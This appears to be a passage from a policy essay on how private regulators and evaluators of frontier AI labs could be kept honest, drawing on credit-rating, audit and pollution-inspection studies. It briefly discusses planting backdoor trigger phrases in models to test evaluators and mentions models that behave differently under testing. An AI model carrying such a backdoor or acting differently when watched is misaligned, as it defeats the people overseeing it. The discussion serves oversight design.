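A further condition is that an agency must be fairly sure of its own evidence. If it is unsure and defaults are rare, it does best to ignore its evidence and predict what usually happens. Suppose 1 percent of model launches lead to a serious incident, and a regulator's tests are right 90 percent of the time, for safe and dangerous models alike. If it follows its tests, it raises an alarm on about 11 percent of launches, and about 92 percent of those alarms are false. A regulator that approves everything is right 99 percent of the time, so it will have a better record than one that follows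 its tests unless the public and the government look at which errors each made.

Some scholars think borrowers buy ratings mainly because financial rules require them, rather than for the information they provide. Jeon and Lovo think both explanations are partly true, and note that the big agencies stayed powerful after the 2008 crisis had ruined their reputations. Labs would also hire private regulators because the law required it, which makes it harder to rely on reputation to keep those regulators honest.

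*Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel 2015) models a rating agency that wants investors to think it credible but also wants borrowers to know privately that it is lenient. When there are few borrowers, as in the market for mortgage securities, this can lead the agency to inflate ratings.

To include this effect in the honesty condition, suppose that after an adverse finding each of the regulator's other clients also leaves with probability 0.1. The required d × r then rises from 0.01 to about 0.11 for a regulator with 50 clients, and from 0.25 to 0.30 for one with two. A long client list therefore protects a regulator mainly when the other clients don't know or don't mind that it is strict. Careful clients might even prefer a strict regulator, which is the effect Ball is counting on.

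### How more regulators can mean more shopping

Adding regulators can make an unsafe model more likely to pass, even if all of the regulators are honest. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one regulator's tests, and the results are independent. A lab that can try two regulators and report only the better result passes 36 percent of the time. With three regulators the figure is 49 percent, and with five it is 67 percent. Real tests would overlap, so the increase would be smaller.

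*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models this kind of shopping. An investment is good or bad with equal probability, and an agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency shows the seller its proposed rating, and the seller pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, and others take every rating at face value. An agency loses reputation if it gives a high rating to an investment that later defaults.

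A second rating agency should give investors more information, but it also lets the seller buy only the more flattering ratings and sell to trusting investors at a higher price. Bolton and colleagues found that, for a broad range of assumptions, the market works less well with two agencies than with one. When they extended the model to two periods, so that the value of a reputation came from future business, the market always worked better with one agency. They also found that an agency is more likely to inflate the ratings of a seller that brings it more business, which the honesty condition would also predict.

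Competition does not always have this effect. In an earlier model by the same economists, banks that sold their own products and advised customers on them oversold less when they faced more competition. The main difference is that a seller of securities can use several ratings at once, so rating agencies don't compete head to head. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, each lab would hire one regulator, so the regulators would compete more directly, but still for the lab's approval rather than the public's. The evidence is also mixed. Jeon and Lovo cite one study in which the established agencies gave higher, less informative ratings once Fitch became a serious rival, and another in which a new entrant to insurance ratings was stricter than the incumbent.

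In a regulatory market, the trusting investor's counterpart is a government that accepts any licensed regulator's approval at face value. A government that checked each regulator's work would be harder to fool, so a lab would gain less by shopping among regulators.

Bolton and colleagues recommend two rules together. Sellers should pay before they learn their rating, so that agencies have no reason to inflate it, and agencies should publish every rating a seller requests, so that sellers can't hide bad ones. Both rules could apply to private regulators, with labs paying in advance and regulators sending all findings, including those from trial assessments, to the government. An agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues also want officials to check its methods. A more drastic remedy is to stop the lab from choosing or paying its own regulator.

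### A model of the whole market

*Both eyes open* models private regulators that choose between high and low quality. A low-quality regulator catches no unsafe companies. A high-quality one spends 1 unit more and, in the main example, catches 60 percent of them. AI companies race one another for a large prize, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. Each company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is high-quality, which it can tell before it decides. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe company.

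The paper compares two ways for a government to reward regulators. One is a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches. The bounty fails because companies behave safely when a regulator invests in good tests, so the regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it invested. It then stops investing, and companies go back to cutting corners.

Under a "vigilant incentive", the government pays every regulator for each company it oversees and takes the money back if the regulator misses an unsafe one. With a payment of 1.2 units, a good regulator whose clients behave safely ends up 0.2 ahead, while a bad regulator loses the payment and ends up with nothing. In the model, many regulators then choose high quality, and companies become safer in the cases that matter most, where they would profit from recklessness but society would be worse off. Some regulators still become complacent when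 their clients have behaved safely for a while.

The paper also modeled a government that regulated companies directly and was just as good as private regulators at catching recklessness. The government deterred recklessness better than the market did, but it also slowed companies down where the risks were too low to justify it. Private regulators stopped investing in those cases because it was unprofitable.

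The vigilant incentive avoids part of the problem with KPMG, because a government can take back a payment without closing the regulator. But the model assumes that the government always finds the unsafe companies that regulators miss. If it found only a quarter of them, a bad regulator would keep its payment three times out of four, and the payment would have to exceed 4 units instead of 1 to make good regulation worthwhile.

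The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, and several parts of it would not hold with only a handful of labs. In the model, companies and regulators learn by copying peers that are doing better. A footnote in the paper concedes that large companies may be more forward-looking and less likely to learn by imitation, though the paper still treats the method as a useful first approximation. Luck also matters more in small groups. Under the paper's formula, a strategy that is no better or worse than the usual one has a 2 percent chance of spreading from one company to all 50, compared with 20 percent in a group of five. The paper fixes several of the model's numbers because earlier work on similar models suggested they made little difference, but it does not test a market of five companies.

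A more serious gap is that the model matches each company with a regulator instead of letting it pick the most lenient one, so no client can threaten to leave, and q is zero. The paper does not model capture, in which companies win over the regulators meant to oversee them. It suggests that capture would be difficult in a thriving market, since a company would have to collude with most of the many regulators. That argument is weak when there are only three regulators and five labs.

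### Judging regulators by their results

All of these remedies require the government to know which regulators are good. The obvious measure, how often their clients have serious incidents, appears to work poorly even when incidents are fairly common.

Suppose labs under a good regulator have a 5 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and labs under a bad one have a 10 percent chance. A statistician would usually want a test that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when two regulators are equally good (5 percent significance) and detects a real difference 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). The number of lab-years needed for each regulator is

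n = [1.96√(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84√(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / 0.05²,

which comes to about 435. A regulator with three labs would need 145 years to collect that much evidence. With 50 clients it would take less than nine years. If the rates were 1 and 2 percent, the requirement would rise to about 2,300 lab-years.

A government could ask the easier question of whether the rate among one regulator's clients exceeds a fixed ceiling of 5 percent. Detecting a true rate of 10 percent would still take about 150 lab-years, or 50 years for a regulator with three labs. Real comparisons would be harder than any of these, because careful labs may choose strict regulators and because models change greatly from year to year. *Both eyes open* suggests that a government could use current audits in related sectors to estimate how well regulators detect problems, but warns that the government may learn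 the answer too late to change course.

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, would supply more cases. For example, a lab might discover that a safeguard had been switched off for a weekend. If each lab had about five near misses a year under a good regulator and ten under a bad one, about five lab-years for each regulator would be enough to tell them apart. A regulator overseeing three labs would reach that in less than two years.

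A near miss is counted only if somebody notices and reports it. A diligent regulator will find more of them, so a high count might mean dangerous labs or good inspection. If the count affects the regulator's license, the regulator and its client both have a reason to keep it low. Near misses may also have different causes from disasters, so a regulator could reduce near misses without doing much to prevent disasters.

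Planted tests avoid some of these problems. Officials could hide known flaws in a system, such as a trigger phrase that makes a model give dangerous answers, and count how many the regulator finds. Distinguishing a regulator that finds 90 percent of them from one that finds 70 percent, with the same significance and power, would take about 62 tests of each regulator. With three labs, that is about 21 tests per lab, which might be possible within a year.

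But the planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, and officials can only plant the kinds they have thought of. The tests are also better at showing whether a regulator can find a flaw than whether it would report one its client wanted to hide, because a lab that knows the flaw is planted won't threaten to leave the regulator over it. A test of the regulator's honesty would have to be kept secret from most of the lab's staff, including the people who want the model to launch on time.

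Planted tests would still help meet the honesty condition, because they raise d, the chance of catching a lax regulator, and a government has more control over d than over r. But if a regulator has two clients and the government would revoke its license only 30 percent of the time, d would have to be at least 0.83.

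## Statistical studies: large clients of credit raters and accountants

Credit rating agencies and audit firms publish judgments of the clients that pay them, so researchers can test whether clients that bring in more money get easier treatment. Most of the evidence on complex debt suggests that they do, but the best-known study of large audit firms found the opposite.

### Favors for large issuers of structured debt

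To create structured debt, a bank bundles thousands of mortgages or other loans and sells investors the right to the repayments in layers, called tranches. The top tranche is paid first and usually has an AAA rating. The lower tranches absorb the first losses, so investors demand more interest on them. The bank, called the issuer, therefore pays less interest if a rating agency lets it put more of the deal into the AAA tranche. A few big issuers bring deal after deal to the same three agencies: Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

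He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, looked for signs of favoritism in the prices of mortgage-backed securities. Investors who suspect that agencies favor big issuers will want a higher return on those issuers' securities, and He and colleagues found that the returns were higher. This is consistent with inflated ratings, but investors could have had other reasons to want more from big issuers. Market share is also a rough measure of an issuer's power over any one agency, since the issuer may give one agency far more work than another.

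Efing and Hau (2015) measured that relationship directly in *Structured debt ratings*. For each deal, they added up the value of everything the issuer had the agency rate in the surrounding 12 months. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76 percent more of this work than it gave Fitch between 1999 and 2011. Because issuers split their business unevenly, Efing and Hau could compare the ratings that the same issuer got from different agencies, so an issuer's general skill or reputation can't explain the result.

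Their main sample had 672 deals by 157 issuers from 1999 to 2011, or 1,404 deal-agency pairs. They translated each rating into the extra interest that investors usually demanded for it, and averaged this over the whole deal. They also controlled for late payments on the underlying loans, guarantees, cash reserves and the number of tranches.

When an agency got about four times as much business from an issuer (one standard deviation), the extra interest implied by its ratings was about a third lower (41 percent using a common approximation for logarithms). On an average deal of $2 billion, this would save roughly $700,000 a year if investors took the ratings at face value.

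The effect was larger when mistakes were harder to spot. Efing and Hau estimate that it was close to zero for a deal with one tranche and more than twice the average effect for a deal with ten. During the credit boom of 2004 to 2006, doing four times as much business with a rater cut the implied interest by about half, compared with about a fifth in the years before the boom and after the crisis.

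Efing and Hau also made a simpler comparison of all an agency's deals with those of its largest 5 percent of clients. The cushion in the table is the share of a deal that ranks below AAA and takes losses first.

| Agency | Cushion, all deals | Cushion, largest clients | Late loans, all deals | Late loans, largest clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 33% | 25% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| S&P | 35% | 27% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
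| Fitch | 24% | 17% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Credit raters let their largest clients keep smaller cushions against losses, even though borrowers in those clients' deals fell behind on payments more often. The deals were also larger, which might have spread the risk better, but the late payments suggest that the loans themselves were no safer.

Efing and Hau quote a 2004 S&P memo that gives some evidence of how commercial concerns got into the ratings. The memo, which the US Justice Department later used in a lawsuit, gave client relationship managers a role in discussing rating criteria.

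The study has weaknesses. It measures relative favors, so it would miss leniency that an agency extended to everyone. Of the 672 deals, 620 were European. The result held in a larger sample of 4,337 deals, but about 80 percent of those observations lacked at least one risk measure.

A harder problem is that issuers may give more work to agencies that already rate their deals favorably. Issuers could also shop for ratings, so a strict agency could lose the work and its opinion would never enter the data. Efing and Hau's method can't fully distinguish agencies that relax their standards for large clients from agencies that were lenient to begin with. The second possibility is hardly better for a government that licenses private regulators, because it means that clients drift toward the lenient ones.

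Other evidence compares whole categories of debt. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes a study by Cornaggia and colleagues of all Moody's ratings on a broad class of bonds from 1980 to 2010. Structured finance was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and it defaulted unusually often for its ratings. I give this less weight than Efing and Hau's comparison because the housing collapse hit the same category.

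### What happened when Fitch grew

Ordinary corporate bonds provide a test of competition. Moody's and S&P long dominated this market, but Fitch went from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share rose much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 percent in air, water and truck transport.

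*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded between 1995 and 2006. It allows for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The estimate falls to one in nine in a comparison of the same companies over time that controls for their finances, and to one in 17 for individual bonds.

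They also found that ratings became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with a speculative ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. This seems worse than a general rise in ratings, because investors can allow for a rise they notice, but they can't recover information that the ratings no longer contain.

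Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring, so raters had less reason to protect one. Rating shopping is a less likely explanation here because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the company paid, so a company couldn't avoid a bad rating by declining to buy it.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so companies there weren't harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn also got similar results when they used the growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 share alone.

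Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved features of industries that might affect both. If they are right, the rise in ratings that Becker and Milbourn measured came from those features, not from competition.

More recent international evidence is closer to Becker and Milbourn's view. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022) summarizes research by Mingyi Hung, Pepa Kraft, Shiheng Wang and Gwen Yu on 26 countries from 1994 to 2019. Outside the United States, S&P and Moody's gave stricter ratings where their market share was larger. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with a rating one step lower for about one company in ten.

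They also used a change that the agencies didn't control. In 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave two Japanese rating agencies official recognition. S&P's share in Japan then fell, and its ratings of Japanese companies rose compared with those of companies elsewhere in the Asia-Pacific region. The financial crisis began at about the same time and may have affected Japan differently from its neighbors, so the SEC's decision may not be the only cause of these changes.

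Hung and colleagues found that credit rating agencies with more market power missed fewer defaults but gave more false warnings. They suggest that overly high ratings hurt an agency more than overly low ones, and that a larger agency has more to lose. A larger market share also usually brings more clients, so these results don't show whether the agencies became stricter because they had fewer rivals or because each client mattered less.

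None of these three studies of corporate bonds found that competition made the established agencies stricter. But this may depend on who pays. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improved the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts. The analysts' forecasts also cover short periods, so mistakes soon become visible.

### Large clients of local audit offices

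Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether auditors favor the clients they depend on. Earlier research had compared each client with the whole accounting firm, and by that measure no client was important, because the largest client of each Big Five firm accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the sales of all the companies the firm audited. But local offices sign the contracts and write the audit reports, and an office that loses a big client may have to cut staff and partners' pay.

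The study matched 6,747 US companies to 499 offices of the Big Five accounting firms for the 1996 financial year. The offices had an average of 13.5 public companies as clients, with a range of 1 to 139. Each client's share of its office's business, estimated from company sales, averaged about 8 percent.

One of their tests looked at going-concern warnings, which auditors issue when they have substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 got a warning. A client whose share of the office's business was 10 percentage points higher had about 13 percent higher odds of a warning, after controlling for its financial health. This is the opposite of what favoritism toward large clients would produce, though the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

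The other test used accruals, which are income and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands, such as an estimate of customer debts it will never collect. Managers can use them to make profits look better or smoother. Among 4,952 companies, a client whose share of its audit office's business was one standard deviation (11 percentage points) higher had unusual accruals about 5 percent smaller, relative to the average. The effect is small but statistically strong, and it again suggests that auditors were a little stricter with important clients.

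Francis, who held a university chair named for KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, when the agency was proposing to bar auditors from selling consulting services to their audit clients. He wrote that he had found no evidence that dependence on large clients made auditors lenient.

I doubt the study can support so much. It assumes that auditors are objective about small clients, so it wouldn't detect leniency toward all clients. It also estimates a client's share of an office's business by dividing the logarithm of the client's sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's public clients, which greatly shrinks the differences between clients. If an office has two clients, one with $10 billion in sales and the other with $10 million, the formula gives the first only 64 percent of the office's business. The measure therefore depends more on how few clients an office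 has than on how much one client dominates it. It also leaves out private companies, which may provide much of a small office's income.

Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a 2009 study by Li that also found auditors to be more conservative when a client was large relative to the office. But *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* reports that larger offices do better audits. Their clients manipulate earnings less, and their auditors issue more going-concern warnings, even after controlling for each client's size relative to the office. An office with few clients may therefore do worse audits overall, even if it doesn't favor its biggest client.

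Accounting has a contrary view too. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Client size, auditor specialization and fraudulent financial reporting*, note that regulators and earlier researchers thought larger clients had more bargaining power and could more easily persuade an auditor to accept aggressive accounting. Reynolds and Francis found little sign of this in their data, where a company's absolute size had no relation to its chance of a going-concern warning.

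Their paper also reviews what happens when companies change auditors to escape a strict one. Companies that had received going-concern warnings were more likely to switch, but did not get better reports from their new auditors. Companies whose auditors had been strict about accruals had some success finding more flexible ones. Switching auditors seems to work better for judgments with a lot of discretion than for a public yes-or-no warning. Oversight of frontier AI would involve both kinds of decision, since a regulator decides whether to approve a model and how hard to test it.

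### Why auditors and rating agencies behaved differently

Reynolds and Francis think the fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighs an auditor's dependence on a large client. Investors who lose money can sue the auditor, and their losses grow with the size of the company. They calculated that a claim for a 10 percent fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. Credit rating agencies had much less to fear, because US courts long tended to treat ratings as opinions.

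Reputation also worked differently, because an office that went easy on a big client kept the fees while the whole accounting firm shared the damage if the audit failed. The firms therefore had good reason to police their offices, and did so by setting common rules about which clients to accept and sharing profits among partners. The local office suffered as well. Reynolds and Francis cite research showing that offices whose audits the SEC had found deficient had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the firm's other offices.

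The accounting firms could also afford to lose almost any client. Efing and Hau's data suggest that this was less true of credit raters in structured debt. Moody's rated $285 billion of securities for Banco Santander, its largest structured debt client, from 1999 to 2011. The whole sample came to about $7 trillion, so Santander accounted for at least 4 percent of the structured debt in the sample that Moody's rated.

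Errors come to light at different speeds too. A going-concern report covers the next year, so an auditor who wrongly gives a failing company a clean report may be embarrassed within months. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before the bonds mature. With structured debt, the errors surfaced sooner but all at once, when the agencies downgraded thousands of securities in 2007 and 2008, after they had collected the fees from the boom.

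These explanations are hard to separate because auditors and rating agencies differ in all of these ways at once. Comparing ratings of structured debt with ratings of corporate bonds helps, since the same agencies issued both under the same law and with the same reputation to protect. The evidence of favors is stronger for structured debt than for corporate bonds, where Becker and Milbourn cite several studies that found no sign of rating shopping. So a weak threat of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. Structured debt was more complicated and had fewer, larger repeat clients. Its issuers could also prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information, whereas agencies could rate a public company from its published accounts.

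### What carries over to frontier AI

None of these studies covers AI oversight, so they can only show how credit raters and accountants have behaved under similar pressures. Regulating frontier AI privately would have more in common with rating structured debt than with auditing, because a regulator would have a few large clients that returned with each new model, and the models would be difficult for anyone else to assess.

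A specialist AI regulator would also depend on each client far more than the agencies in the rating studies did. Efing and Hau found favors even among agencies that rated hundreds of issuers. Some of the audit offices in Reynolds and Francis's sample had only one or two public clients, and removing those offices didn't change the result on going-concern warnings. But those offices belonged to firms with thousands of other clients and a national reputation to protect. A specialist AI regulator would have no such firm behind it, unless a large company in another business set it up.

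The difference between corporate bonds and structured debt suggests that access to information matters. Before a model's release, a lab can decide what outsiders see, much as an issuer of structured debt could. After release, others can test it without the lab's permission. A government could encourage rival regulators to publish assessments of models released by labs that aren't their clients, as Moody's and S&P did for companies that refused to pay. This would make it riskier for a regulator to approve a dangerous launch, though it wouldn't stop one.

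A private regulator's mistakes would come to light at different speeds. Users start trying to get around a model's safeguards as soon as it is released, so a regulator that had approved weak ones might be embarrassed within a week. If it failed to notice that a model behaved differently under testing, or could help with a rare kind of attack, years might pass before anyone found out. The auditing evidence is a better guide to mistakes that surface quickly, and the ratings evidence to those that surface slowly.

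Liability is harder to copy in AI regulation. Lawsuits deter a big accounting firm because it has a lot to lose, while a regulator with two or three clients would have little money to pay damages. Auditors may also be strict with large clients partly to protect themselves, and Reynolds and Francis ask whether this strictness is excessive and mostly a response to the threat of lawsuits. An AI regulator in the same position might delay safe models to protect itself, and a government that counted only the dangers the regulator missed would mistake this for good work.

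## A field experiment: inspectors who are assigned and paid from a common fund

The studies of credit ratings can't fully distinguish agencies that become lenient to please a big client from agencies that a big client chose because they were already lenient. An experiment can, if it randomly takes the choice away from some clients. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report such an experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to change who picked, paid and checked the auditors of several hundred factories.

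### How plants bought clean reports

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit the plant in three seasons and measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney smoke. The rules looked strict, since a firm could lose its certificate for filing false reports and could keep the same client for at most three years in a row.

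Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit cost around $800 at a typical textile mill, and most of the plants were textile mills. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent engineering colleges to repeat them without warning. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as legal, while the colleges found that 56 percent were.

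### What the experiment changed

The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before.

Under the new rules, a random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use. A central pool paid the auditor a flat $900, which covered the work and left a small profit. The colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

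The new rules removed about 80 percent of the false reports of compliance, closing 23 points of the 29-percentage-point gap between the auditors' figures and the colleges'. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so they already knew how to do honest work and did more of it under the new terms. That is encouraging for frontier AI, because a government couldn't easily replace the few organizations able to test the models.

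Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the drop at 28 percent. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and other samples taken there were also high.

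Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The dirtiest plants changed their behavior because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. When it found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70 percent of the time. When pollution was below one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time.

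### Which part did the work

Plants under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment measures their combined effect. The sample was too small to test each change alone, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would fail without the others. If plants could still pick their auditors, a flat fee would not stop them from shopping for a lenient one. If no one checked the auditors' work, they could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If auditors were assigned but paid less than the tests cost, they could not afford to run them.

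The experiment gives weaker evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and the colleges' checks. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but the researchers did not randomize that timing. Firms whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants that still hired them directly, apparently because they realized that checks could happen there too. The experiment does not isolate the effect of random assignment or of the central pool, the parts that most proposals for AI borrow.

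The closest evidence on assignment alone comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw. It took effect in each town when the current auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) could compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting. Debt repayments rose by 9 percent and budget surpluses by 8 percent, mainly because towns collected more property tax. The share of auditors who won a second term fell from 57 percent to 1 percent.

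Politics and neglect can both weaken such reforms. In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities regained the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees. Gujarat extended random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits whom. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, examined audits of 26 large industrial units there. Only six of the audits gave total emissions, and five of those figures were wrong. Some readings did not match the regulator's own, and the regulator had not pursued the missing data. The state had also abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. The chapter did not compare assigned auditors with hired ones, so it doesn't show that random assignment failed. It does suggest that the practice can continue after the checks around it have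 weakened.

### Five labs and three evaluators

The nearest equivalents of these auditors in AI are evaluators, organizations that test models, whether or not they also set requirements as a private regulator would. Suppose a government assigned three evaluators to five labs. A lab could no longer dismiss an evaluator over an adverse finding, which sets q to zero in the honesty condition. Labs could still offer rewards such as consulting contracts, so the required d × r in the earlier example with two clients would fall only from 0.5 to 0.25. The government would still have to monitor the evaluators, though half as closely.

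Random assignment would be predictable with only a few AI evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 18 audit firms worked under the new rules, so a plant could hardly predict which one would come. A lab facing three evaluators could learn the habits of all three and prepare its model for each. Rotation can make this worse. If there are only two evaluators and a lab can't have the same one twice in a row, it knows which one comes next. If only one organization can test for a certain danger, random assignment is impossible.

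Random assignment would also be hard on the evaluators. If each of the five labs independently drew one of three evaluators at random, at least one evaluator would have no lab in 38 percent of years. The government could guarantee each evaluator a lab or two, but that would make the assignments even easier to predict.

Evaluators also need time to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client, even though long assignments let auditors and clients grow close. The Italian results are partly reassuring, since the gains lasted through the auditors' three-year terms. But the gains came mostly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. Few AI evaluators would be that removed from the labs, because labs and evaluators hire from the same small group of researchers. Vannutelli also found larger gains where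 auditors had more expertise, so a government that looked for evaluators with no ties to the labs might get less expertise and lose some of the benefit.

Repeat checks carry over to frontier AI better than random assignment does. With five labs, a government could afford to repeat part of every evaluation instead of rechecking a random fifth of them. It would have to choose the checkers carefully. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the repeat checks were certified for a different class of plant, so they could never take the audit firms' clients. If three evaluators checked one another, each might exaggerate a rival's mistakes, or go easy on a rival that would soon be checking it. A government laboratory would avoid both problems.

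Accuracy is also harder to define for AI models. Measurements of the same smoke should be similar, but honest teams testing a model by attacking it may disagree about whether it could help someone build a weapon. The Gujarat pay formula averaged many readings for each auditor. Five labs would produce far fewer results, so an accuracy bonus would probably have to depend on whether auditors find deliberately planted flaws.

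### Who would collect the money and choose the evaluator

Similar arrangements have been proposed for AI. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommended that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. An oversight board could require auditor rotation, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expected that having a public body appoint private auditors would reduce conflicts of interest but cause delays that could limit the supply of audits. It also noted that private auditors might see less evidence than a public authority would.

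In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that frontier companies pay about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each, into a common fund. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would bring the first members together and provide the initial funding.

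Even the smallest of these contributions would cover the $9 million fee that kept two regulators open in the earlier hypothetical example. The fund would also make evaluators less dependent on any one lab. If five labs paid equally, each would provide a fifth of every evaluator's income, but the proposed formula would make the shares far from equal. If one company paid $50 million and four paid $10 million each, the largest would supply 56 percent of the money. If the fund were voluntary, that company could threaten to leave, which would hurt every evaluator at once. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but it would need a better formula, since a lab that rents its computing has less capital spending than one that builds its own data centers.

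A fund would also be the only buyer of evaluations, a monopsony. Its board would decide which evaluators qualify, which methods to accept and whose contracts to renew, so it could keep out a strict evaluator without rejecting any of its findings. A lab with influence over the board would therefore have some influence over every evaluator, whereas a lab that pays evaluators directly has to win them over one at a time.

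The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund provides a small warning. It has raised more than $10 million since 2023 from the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropists. An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, and Koivula and Tlaie cite that arrangement as a precedent. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since. The change probably did little harm to a fund that gives research grants, but it would matter much more if the fund decided who tests each company's models.

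The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also sees the labs' role differently from Koivula and Tlaie. It wrote in a technical report that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth of outside testing to the developers. Fathom, a group that advocates licensed verifiers, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that OpenAI has gone further and proposed that developers retain their own auditors.

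Some of the labs prefer a single body that they would fund together. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices US brokers under federal supervision. Labs would at first volunteer their models up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a similar body. Few firms could hurt FINRA by refusing to cooperate because it collects from thousands of them, whereas an AI body would collect from about five.

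Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose that labs pay for shared testing tools, but that only outside money pay for deciding what "safe" means. The labs would also sign multiyear agreements that tie funding to access, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. This is a useful addition to Koivula and Tlaie's plan, because an evaluator with secure funding still depends on the lab for access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that labs now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

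### What assignment does to competition

Hadfield and Clark want companies to choose regulators on cost and efficiency. Under assignment at a fixed fee, a regulator that finds a cheaper or less disruptive method wins no extra clients. Losing that incentive did very little harm in Gujarat, because plants had been shopping for clean reports and had pushed the price below the cost of an honest audit. But those auditors measured a prescribed list of pollutants and filled in a standard form, and were not expected to invent better methods. Private regulators would write requirements, so a lab assigned a new regulator every few years might have to rebuild its safety procedures each time. The experiment therefore supports assigning inspectors more strongly than assigning regulators.

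A government could separate setting requirements from testing. Each lab would choose the private regulator whose requirements it preferred, and a fund would assign a separate evaluator to test the results. Regulators could still compete on cost, but a lenient one would risk being exposed by tests it didn't control. This would need more organizations than a single layer of regulators, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found few outside evaluators, with the same ones working for several developers.

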